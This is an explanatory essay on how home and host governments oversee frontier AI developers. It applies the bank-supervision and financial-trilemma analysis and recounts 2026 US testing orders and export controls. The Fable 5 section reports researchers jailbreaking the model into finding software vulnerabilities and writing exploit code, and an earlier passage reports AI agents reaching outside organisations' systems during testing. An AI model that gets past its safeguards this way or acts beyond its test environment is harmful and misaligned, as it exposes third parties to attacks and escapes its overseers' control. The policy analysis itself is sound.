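# Overseeing frontier AI developers across borders: international coordination and national control

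## Who oversees AI developers that operate in many countries

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few exist, most of them American or Chinese, but people use their models almost everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and affect billions of users. It also reproduces a count of the "notable" AI models of 2024, of which 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. The count includes models that were influential or popular without being the most capable, so it is only a rough guide to where frontier models come from.

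National governments still hold the power to oversee these companies. A developer's home state is the country whose law governs the developer itself, usually the one where it has its headquarters. A host state is any other country where people use the developer's models or feel their effects. For a developer based in San Francisco, the United States is the home state, and Brazil, Kenya and Japan are host states. The home state is less clear for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. The European Union makes much of its AI law centrally, so for most purposes it acts as one large host state.

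Most governments only host AI developers that are based elsewhere. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels research centre CERRE, groups Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore as "middle powers" that face concentrated and largely foreign private power. The project's supporters include Amazon and Microsoft. Smaller and poorer countries are unlikely to be in a better position than Japan.

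In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) reached the systems of outside organisations while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). Within weeks of the first reports, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

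### One model, several governments

When an American developer trains a model, its own staff can inspect everything and stop the run at any time. The US government can do so only if US law provides for it. Part of the training may take place in a data centre abroad, where the local government controls the building permits and perhaps the electricity supply. That government could in principle close the site, but its officials would learn very little about what the model can do by inspecting the building. Countries whose citizens will later use the model have no control over it at this stage and may not know that it exists. This stage can last longer than outsiders suppose because, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public.

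Governments test some models before release. In the United States, developers' main government contact for this testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. All five major American developers take part by agreement. The centre had no permanent legal standing when Tom's Hardware reported on the arrangement in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, does similar work on models that developers choose to share. Neither body has the power to order changes to a model.

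A presidential order of June 2026 added another voluntary channel. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Developers that join face a real wait, but joining is optional. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August, so a host government cannot judge how much weight to give a pass.

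CAISI's remit gives host governments a further reason to be careful about relying on its test results. NIST's page for the centre, now renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. (The new name fits a presidential order that renames AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.) A host state that used the centre's results would depend on a body that is also instructed to resist host-state rules. The results may still be accurate, but nobody designed the centre to look after foreign users.

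After release, the developer usually keeps the model on servers it owns or rents, which may be in several countries. Customers reach the model over the internet, often through a cloud company's service. The developer or the cloud company can cut off a customer or a whole region, and a government can order a company on its territory to do so. A country with local servers and staff therefore has more leverage over these companies than one whose citizens connect to servers abroad.

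Host states have the most authority at the last step. They can regulate the hospital or bank that uses the model, penalise the developer's local subsidiary, or keep the service off their market. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, and the Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the work of Bengio and colleagues. But authority over the market comes late, so a ban on sale cannot undo an accident during training or testing.

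Oversight works differently for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run it. After publication, the developer can no longer shut the model down, and a government that wants to stop it has to find everyone who holds a copy. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Because the parameters were public, CAISI needed no authority over Z.ai to do this, but without that authority it could not have required Z.ai to change anything.

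### What a supervisor can do that an evaluator cannot

Supervision is continuing oversight of a particular company by officials who can demand information and order changes. People often use the word loosely to cover rule-writing, model evaluation and auditing as well. Rule-writing sets duties for a whole class of companies in advance and leaves open who will check compliance. A model evaluation tests how a model performs on a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. An audit, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is a formal review of a model's performance and effects, or of an organisation's compliance with standards and procedures. An evaluator may learn that a model can break into a bank's computer systems, and an auditor may learn that the developer skipped its own safety procedure, but neither can make the developer act on the finding.

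These activities work best together. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that regulators oversee how developers comply with broad safety principles, while independent third parties test the models for dangerous capabilities and check the developers' main claims. It recommends this demanding oversight only for companies that build frontier systems, and lighter oversight for the rest.

Wills gives the fullest account of what a supervisor of AI developers would do in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He models the role on bank supervision and gives supervisors two powers. The first is to gather information outside an ordinary investigation. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level, without first having to suspect a breach. The second is discretion over how to respond.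 They might give informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a product or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Supervisors need both powers to spot a problem as it develops and act on it.

Wills would base AI supervision on a legal prohibition. A developer could not carry out certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it submitted to supervision. It would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors would also see how the company uses its unreleased models internally, which matters because much can happen before release. The home state's position is so strong because a state's prohibition on training affects only companies that train within that state's jurisdiction. Kenya could pass the same statute, but an American developer that trains nothing there would not need to submit to supervision.

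Rosenbacke and colleagues describe bank supervisors' powers as a ladder. Supervisors can first ask a question, then issue a warning, then give an order, and finally act, for instance by freezing a product, blocking a dividend or requiring the bank to raise capital. Everyone knows the next rung in advance, and supervisors use the lower rungs far more often than the top one. An AI developer answers a question differently when the person asking can halt a release than when an outside researcher asks it.

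The banking approach needs adapting for AI. Extra capital absorbs a bank's losses, but a developer has no equivalent reserve that could absorb the effects of a dangerous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead propose a short published list of actions that a supervisor could stop: training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases of models above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). They apply this standard to Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and judge that the plan provides access but not independent funding or any authority to stop the company. In their reading, no frontier developer had yet named an outsider with that authority.

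Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that would start under a contract with the developers and be paid from a pooled fund, with legislation to follow. Wills envisions public officials in the role from the start. A contract is useful across borders because the parties can agree that it covers a company's operations in every country. But it binds only the companies that sign it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think it would need a law behind it to last.

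*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists regulatory powers that include requesting information, investigating sites, requiring audits, publicly naming offenders, withdrawing licences and denying market access. A developer's home state could use all of them. A host state can realistically deny market access, and can use the other powers to the extent that the developer has offices or staff on its territory or wants to keep selling there.

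Which countries oversee a developer depends partly on whether the law regulates the company or the use of its products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. If governments followed this advice, more of the oversight would fall to the few countries where large developers are based. Every country can enforce rules on use, but these rules only indirectly affect what developers do in their labs.

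Wills lists several well-known faults of supervision. Officials can use their discretion arbitrarily, companies may not know how to comply, and officials can become too deferential to an industry that pays much more than they earn. Supervisors may also block useful products, and the secrets they hold make them a target for hackers. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should supervise only where no other form of regulation would achieve the aim, where the aim outweighs the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could actually achieve it. Wills thinks supervision of frontier developers meets these conditions. The last condition is doubtful for a host state acting alone, because its officials may lack both the access and the authority that supervision requires.

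### Why governments consider acting together, and what it costs

Bengio and colleagues give four reasons for international action, the most basic of which is cross-border harm. A government that supervises its own developers gains the jobs and tax revenue they bring, while part of any damage falls on people abroad who cannot vote in its elections. A fault in a widely used model can also spread to every application that depends on it, in any country. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes a recent example from December 2025, when the chatbot Grok, from the American company xAI, began generating thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent. The article treats this as a case study in missing coordination, but xAI's home government could have acted alone. The case is therefore better evidence that a developer's decisions can cause large-scale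 harm than that an international agreement would have prevented it.

Such harm is also difficult to investigate, because the victim may live in one country while the records are held in another. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies a lack of standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, and suggests the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a precedent.

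Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of moving to escape stricter rules. Frontier developers depend on large data centres and scarce staff, so they cannot move as easily as a holding company can change its registered address. They can still place new work in a lenient country, or threaten to, and the threat may be enough to make lawmakers weaken a law. Governments feel a similar pressure even when no company moves. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries will not adopt comparable ones.

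Governments also differ in their capacity to oversee AI developers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a regulator cannot build its own copy to study. Testing a developer's model requires access to it and specialists whom developers also want to hire. Many governments could write a good AI law but would have nobody to enforce it. Sharing test results would help them more than another set of principles.

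The remaining reason is incompatible rules. If two countries require different tests for the same risk, a developer may run both at extra cost, skip one of the markets, or design mainly to satisfy the paperwork. Bengio and colleagues warn that such differences can fragment markets or make safety measures less effective. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) records that the G7 countries committed in 2024 to making their approaches work together better, while accepting that their policies would differ.

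Coordination also has drawbacks. It constrains national sovereignty, and negotiations among countries with different priorities and values can take a long time. Bengio and colleagues add that coordination reduces experimentation with different rules and leaves countries less room to fit regulation to their own culture, economy and institutions. The loss of experimentation deserves more weight in AI than in an older industry because evidence on which risk management practices work is still limited, and a mistake in a common rule would affect every country that adopted it. Delay also does more harm when models improve month by month and major legislation usually takes years even in a single country.

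Not every cross-border problem needs a treaty. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that well-designed domestic law can influence companies abroad, partly by setting an example that others copy. Bengio and colleagues leave open where coordination is needed and what form it should take.

Banking offers the longest experience with that choice. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions to write common standards, while national authorities still largely supervise individual banks. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created in 2009 after the global financial crisis, monitors risks to the financial system and recommends responses, but it cannot compel a country to follow them. Governments could divide the oversight of AI developers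 in the same way, but they could not yet write comparable standards. Bank supervisors can base theirs on agreed measures such as capital, whereas researchers cannot yet give a reliable, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Even with shared standards, bank supervisors still face the conflict between stability, open markets and national control that economists call the financial trilemma.

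## Why stability, open markets and national control conflict

Most governments want a stable financial system, banks that can operate freely across borders, and the right to decide for themselves how to supervise banks and handle their failures. *The Financial Trilemma* (Schoenmaker, 2011) argues that they can have any two of these but not all three. The name is modeled on the older monetary trilemma, which holds that a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own monetary policy.

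Financial stability is a public good, because nobody can keep a country from enjoying it and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. When a government rescues a bank that does half its business abroad, foreigners who pay nothing receive much of the benefit. The government answers to its own taxpayers, so it may let the bank close even when a rescue would be worth the cost to the affected countries as a whole.

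### How a government decides whether to rescue a bank

Suppose a large international bank is failing, and the authorities must either put in money or close it. Let B be the total benefit of keeping it open, mainly from avoiding panic and lost lending. Let C be the net cost, meaning the cost of keeping it open minus the cost of closing it. An authority that cared equally about every country would rescue the bank whenever B > C.

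The home country receives only a share, h, of the benefit, B, and the rest goes abroad. If the home government has to pay the whole cost, C, it will act only when hB > C, or h > C/B. The problem arises when B > C but hB ≤ C, because a rescue is then worth its cost overall but not to the home country alone.

Other countries could contribute. In Schoenmaker's model they meet during the crisis, each offers a sum, and the rescue goes ahead if the offers cover the cost. But a country that expects the others to offer nothing has no reason to make an offer, unless it would pay the entire bill itself. If no country would, it is an equilibrium for all of them to offer nothing, meaning that no country can do better by changing its own offer alone. There may be other equilibria, including ones in which the countries split the bill, but Schoenmaker expects closure in most cases. Supervisors can learn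 to cooperate because they deal with each other every year, but he doubts that countries will learn to cooperate on rescues in the same way, because crises are rare and the sums at stake are large.

How much this matters depends on how international the banks are. Schoenmaker uses 2005 figures for the 60 largest banks, averaging the foreign shares of their assets, income and staff. The home share is 78% for American banks, 86% for Asian-Pacific banks and 53% for European banks. If these figures stand in for h, the benefits of rescuing a typical American bank must reach about 1.3 times the cost before the United States would pay alone. For a typical European bank, the threshold is about 1.9 times the cost.

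The share of a bank's business in a country is only a rough guide to how much that country would suffer if the bank failed. The four largest Australian banks do just 13% of their business in New Zealand but hold 87% of its banking market (Schoenmaker, 2017, *A Trans-Tasman Banking Union?*), so New Zealand could lose far more from a failure than the 13% suggests.

### Fortis and the Icelandic banks in 2008

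Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch banking and insurance group with large subsidiaries in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In 2007 it joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and by the summer of 2008 investors doubted that it could finance its share. In the last week of September, large clients withdrew deposits and Fortis lost access to overnight loans from other banks, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010).

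On the evening of 28 September the three governments announced that they would invest €11.2 billion, according to a European Commission decision on the case. The Financial Mirror reported that Belgium would put in €4.7 billion, the Netherlands €4 billion and Luxembourg €2.5 billion, each for 49% of the Fortis bank in its own country. The announcement failed to stop the run on deposits, and the joint effort then broke down, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*. The Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses, including Fortis's share of ABN AMRO. Belgium raised its stake in the Belgian bank to 99% and agreed to sell most of it to BNP Paribas of France.

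The governments had planned for such a case. EU supervisors, central banks and finance ministries had signed a memorandum on crisis cooperation in 2005, and the authorities had updated a separate one for Fortis after the ABN AMRO purchase. Schoenmaker attributes the breakdown to conflicting aims. Belgium hoped to keep the group whole and based in Brussels, while the Netherlands wanted ABN AMRO back in Dutch hands. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision adds that the two countries' supervisors had shared information for years and still assessed the situation differently.

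Fortis fits the model only in part. In the model's pessimistic outcome nobody pays, but here three governments paid a great deal, and Schoenmaker complains that splitting the group made the overall bill high. Part of the quarrel was also about who would own ABN AMRO, which neither B nor C includes.

The governments took quite a different approach to Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that got into trouble in the same weeks. On 9 October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee its borrowing together, with shares of 60.5%, 36.5% and 3%. These shares roughly matched how much of Dexia each country's public bodies and institutional investors already owned, which probably spared the governments an argument over how to divide the guarantee. So countries can improvise a shared rescue in a crisis, at least when their interests align.

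Iceland's banks had expanded abroad on a much larger scale relative to the size of their home country. Kaupthing, one of the three that failed, operated in 13 other jurisdictions and reported that about 70% of its 2007 operating profits came from outside Iceland. Between 7 and 9 October 2008, the Icelandic authorities took over Landsbanki, Glitnir and Kaupthing. The regulator announced that Kaupthing's domestic deposits were fully guaranteed and that its Icelandic branches would open as usual.

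Abroad, each host government looked after its own savers. Britain moved the online deposits of Kaupthing's British subsidiary to another bank, and Germany stopped payments at the German branch. These measures could hurt other host countries. A related bank on the Isle of Man had placed roughly half its balance sheet with the British subsidiary, and the British proceedings froze more than £590 million of its assets. The island's government then announced that it would spend up to £150 million to partly compensate savers.

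Landsbanki had collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands through branches under the name Icesave. The law firm CMS's *European court rules in favour of Iceland over Icesave* explains that branches are legally part of the parent bank, so Iceland's guarantee fund was responsible for the deposits. City AM's *Iceland wins Icesave case over bank deposits* reports that Britain and the Netherlands repaid the savers when the bank collapsed and sought the money from Iceland. The court of the European Free Trade Association, to which Iceland belongs, dismissed the case against Iceland in January 2013. It held that the European directive on deposit guarantees did not oblige the state to ensure payment in a systemic crisis of that size, EUobserver reported. The rules made the home country's fund responsible but did not settle who would pay if the fund could not.

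If Kaupthing's profits are a fair guide to h, Iceland would have rescued it alone only if the benefits exceeded 3.3 times the cost. But the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision puts more weight on capacity. The banks had become too big for Iceland to rescue, and perhaps to supervise properly. A government will let a bank fail if it cannot pay for a rescue or does not want to, so the Icelandic case is weaker evidence about incentives than it first appears.

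### Applying the model to an AI safety measure

Schoenmaker's papers are about banks, so applying the trilemma to AI developers is an inference and needs some new definitions. Shared safety replaces financial stability and means protecting people in every country from harm that crosses borders. Open markets means that people almost anywhere can use a model on similar terms. National control means that each government has the final say over the developers and services under its law. This trilemma differs from two others that have been called the "AI trilemma". Mallaby's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* concerns America's wish to stay ahead of China, calm its public and keep innovation going, while Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* concerns the lack of any major power that combines the reach to enforce rules,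 a strong AI industry and a commitment to human rights.

Bank rescues use public money during a crisis. AI has no lender of last resort that could mount one, so bank regulation in normal times is a closer comparison. Money and Banking's *The Other Trilemma* points out that banks pay for prevention in good times by holding more capital and cash than they would choose to. National regulators have less reason to demand such prevention if much of the benefit goes abroad.

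A safety measure might require, for example, three months of testing before release. B is now the harm the measure is expected to prevent in all countries, and C is its total cost, including staff time, lost sales and the wait for users. The home state receives share h of the benefit and bears share k of the cost. A joint authority acting for everyone would adopt the measure if B > C, whereas the home state would adopt it if hB > kC.

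Schoenmaker's version is the special case in which the home state pays for everything, so k = 1. The burden of an AI safety measure is usually more spread out. The developer's staff and many of its shareholders may live in the home state, but if the measure delays a model, customers abroad also have to wait.

The two examples below use illustrative numbers, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real measure.

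| | Costly testing before release | Cutting off users abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit, B | 100 | 40 |
| Total cost, C | 40 | 60 |
| Home share of benefit, h | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Home share of cost, k | 1 | 0.3 |
| Benefit to the home state, hB | 30 | 20 |
| Cost to the home state, kC | 40 | 18 |
| Does the home state act? | No | Yes |
| Net effect on the world if it acts | +60 | −20 |

In the testing example, the home state would lose 10 by acting, so it does nothing, and the world misses out on a net gain of 60. The other countries would gain 70 if it acted, so they could pay it just over 10 to do so and still be almost 60 better off.

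In the other example, the home state orders its developer to cut off foreign users' access to a model it considers risky. The home state gets half of the safety benefit, but foreign users bear most of the loss. The home state gains 2 and everyone else loses 22, so the others would be better off paying it just over 2 to leave the service running.

The home state acts when its share of the benefit divided by its share of the cost (h/k) is larger than the total cost divided by the total benefit (C/B). If h and k are equal, it makes the same choice as a joint authority would, however small its share of the benefit. If h is smaller than k, it will reject some measures that are worth taking, and if h is larger than k, it will take some that are not. Schoenmaker's home state can err only by doing too little, because it bears the whole cost, but an AI developer's home state can also do too much if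 it can pass the cost on to people abroad.

Estimating h for a real developer would be hard. Foreign revenue may be a poor stand-in, because harm from AI does not have to follow sales. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems during a test, as happened in 2026, that company may never have bought anything from the developer.

### What each choice gives up

Governments that keep open markets and national control give up some shared safety. European governments were in this position before the 2008 crisis, according to *Post-Crisis Reversal in Banking and Insurance Integration* (Schoenmaker, 2013). The same still applies to banks from large countries, because a large home state can afford a rescue but has little reason to consider the damage abroad. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to its American brokerage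 so it could wind down in an orderly way. Lehman's London firm had relied on the parent company for cash, which stopped when the parent filed for bankruptcy.

AI is mostly in this position today. Because testing before release is voluntary in the United States, users abroad get whatever level of safety the developer and its home government settle on, plus anything their own governments can add at the point of sale.

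To keep both safety and open markets, governments would have to give up the final say. In banking, this means a binding treaty on joint supervision and on who pays for a rescue, as euro countries have in their banking union. Smaller countries might have little influence under such a treaty. Schoenmaker calculates that if Australia and New Zealand shared rescue costs according to the size of their economies, Australia would pay 86.7% and New Zealand 13.3%, and he warns that the larger country might then make the key decisions. Besides contributing money to a joint authority for AI, the United States would have to accept that an international vote could stop an American training run. Other countries would have to accept a release that they had voted against.

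A country can also keep safety and national control by partly closing its market. New Zealand requires foreign banks with large retail businesses to run them through a local subsidiary with its own capital. Large banks must also be able to keep their core services going if the parent fails. The banks lose some of the savings of operating as a single bank, and a parent's collapse can still harm its subsidiary. When the American firm Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, its London subsidiary was solvent, but other firms would not deal with it directly and the Bank of England had to act as a go-between.

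The closed-market option is even weaker for AI than for banking. A bank's subsidiary can stay solvent when its parent fails because it has its own capital. A copy of a model on a local server has the same parameters as the original, and so the same flaws. Local servers give a government more control over the copy, but they do not stop someone abroad from using the original to attack the country's hospitals over the internet. Under the trilemma, any two of the goals are compatible, but with AI, a country that closes its market and supervises everything inside its borders may still not be safe.

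### How strict the conflict is

Governments facing a trilemma usually settle for a compromise among the three goals rather than fully achieving two and giving up the third. James makes this point about the monetary trilemma in *How to understand policy trilemmas*, noting that no country has completely free capital flows or complete control of its monetary policy. Compromise is also possible in overseeing AI. With h at 0.3 and k at 1, the home state will still adopt any measure whose benefit is more than 3.3 times its cost. Low-cost precautions against serious harm could easily pass that test. The conflict is sharpest for high-cost measures such as long delays, whose ratio of benefit to cost is lower.

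A government can also give some weight to foreigners' interests. Australian and New Zealand law requires each country's bank supervisor to avoid, as far as reasonably practicable, actions likely to harm the other country's financial stability. In the testing example, the home state would act if it counted a little over one-seventh of the benefit to other countries as its own. Such a legal duty is much easier to agree on than a joint authority, though no severe crisis has yet tested the Australian and New Zealand version.

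When a measure is worth its total cost, the countries that gain can compensate those that lose and still come out ahead, but these side payments are hard to organise. Suppose the 70 of foreign benefit in the testing example is split equally among seven countries. Each gains 10, but the home state needs just over 10 in compensation, so no country would pay alone. Any two could easily cover it, but each would prefer that two others did. The problem Schoenmaker describes for rescues therefore also applies to side payments.

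The home state also has reasons to bargain in bad faith. It and its developer know the true cost of a safety measure better than anyone abroad, so they can exaggerate it. They might also hold back a measure they would have taken anyway, hoping someone will pay for it. To prevent this, the paying countries would want to inspect the developer and check that the work was done. Schoenmaker recommends joint supervision for a similar reason, since banks and governments may take more risks when others share the losses. Side payments therefore reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because the home state has to accept some outside checking in return for the money.

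Money and Banking argues that countries must agree in advance on how to share costs, because in a crisis regulators have neither the time nor the inclination to negotiate. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision thought a broad international agreement on sharing such costs was unlikely in the short term, even though countries can add up these losses in money afterwards.

All of this assumes that countries agree on B. With AI they often will not, because the harm may never have happened before and no one can say how likely it is. Suppose the home state thinks the testing in the example would prevent only half as much harm as the other countries believe. Its expected benefit is then 15, and the payment it needs rises from just over 10 to just over 25. If it thinks the danger is imaginary, it will want the full cost of 40. The others might still pay, but a government that sees no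 point in the testing may do it carelessly.

Such disagreement also affects whether countries should pool their powers at all. Schoenmaker cites a model by the economists Thorsten Beck and Wolf Wagner in which international supervision is more likely to help when failures do a lot of damage abroad and when the countries are similar. AI probably meets the first condition but is much further from meeting the second, because the Chinese, American and European approaches that Risse compares differ even in what regulation is supposed to protect. In the same model, small countries can gain more from pooling than large ones, even if they have little influence over decisions, because failures elsewhere can hurt them badly. Pooling may therefore appeal most to governments that have no frontier developer to supervise.

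Rivalry can increase the home state's loss from acting. Suppose that testing delays its leading developer and lets a rival country catch up, and that the home state values its lost lead at 25. Its loss then rises from 10 to 35. The world may be no worse off, because the rival gains what the home state loses, but the home state needs a much larger payment to act. It may also refuse money from the rival, the country most eager to see it slow down. By contrast, when Belgium and the Netherlands quarrelled over a bank, neither feared that winning would make the other a military threat.

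If the rival adopts the same measure, however, the lead doesn't change and the extra cost of 25 disappears. Mallaby similarly thinks that slowing AI development would probably require the United States and China to agree. A measure that neither would take alone could then suit both, provided each could check that the other was carrying it out.

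## What the developer's home government can do alone

A home government can oversee its own developers without an international agreement. In 2026 the United States tried several ways of doing this, including voluntary testing and export controls.

### The voluntary order of 2 June 2026

President Trump postponed the ceremony for an AI order because he had concerns about it, then less than two weeks later signed a similar order that set up voluntary sharing of models before release (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days of government access to advanced models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), while the final version asks for up to 30.

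Presidents use executive orders to direct federal agencies, and an order can bind private companies only where some other law gives the president that power. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) lets developers choose whether to give the government their models. Those that do also help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model after the government. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That statement limits only what agencies may do under the order, so they could still use other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

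For foreign users, the framework mainly means a longer wait, since the government and the partners get access before the public. The order also directs officials to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital in Nairobi may run the same faulty software, but it gets early access only if the developer and the US government choose it as a partner. It could still benefit indirectly, because the order creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and a repair to widely used software protects anyone who installs it.

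At the start of August, the White House invited companies to review its AI safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Outsiders were not given a chance to review it, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to publish it.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

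On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

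At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) states that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The shutdown took longer for at least one customer, the programmer Simon Willison, whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

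The order covered only foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it applied to them inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because, as it later explained, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its older models stayed available to everyone. The export rules' definition of "foreign national" leaves out lawful residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so the order covered an Indian citizen visiting California but not one with permanent residence there.

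The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, blocking foreigners from Fable did very little to hinder a foreign attacker, who could have used Kimi instead. This is Anthropic's evidence about its own product, though it adds that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Fable is Mythos with safeguards added, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official could reasonably worry about such a jailbreak even if the Amazon technique fell far short of one. Lutnick's letter did not explain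 the concern in any detail.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. A letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. After the requirement ended, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners.

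In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests), which it says stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, which affects users everywhere. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. But when Lutnick relaxed the controls in his letter of 26 June, he cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so the promises probably helped to end the dispute, and cooperation by then looked much less voluntary than it had on 2 June.

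### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. It can also privately notify a single company, in what is called an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security, it has sent such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The Anthropic letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

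Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the second ground, but the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

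A more basic objection is that people who use a model over the internet receive only its answers, not the model. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law did not give the bureau that power.

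The department's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Access could then transfer some of what the developer built. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt object code. If the risk of reconstruction does not make object code an export, the risk of distillation should not make access to a model one either. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

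Other lawyers were less sceptical. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. He also suggested that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. That argument is hard to apply to the June letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

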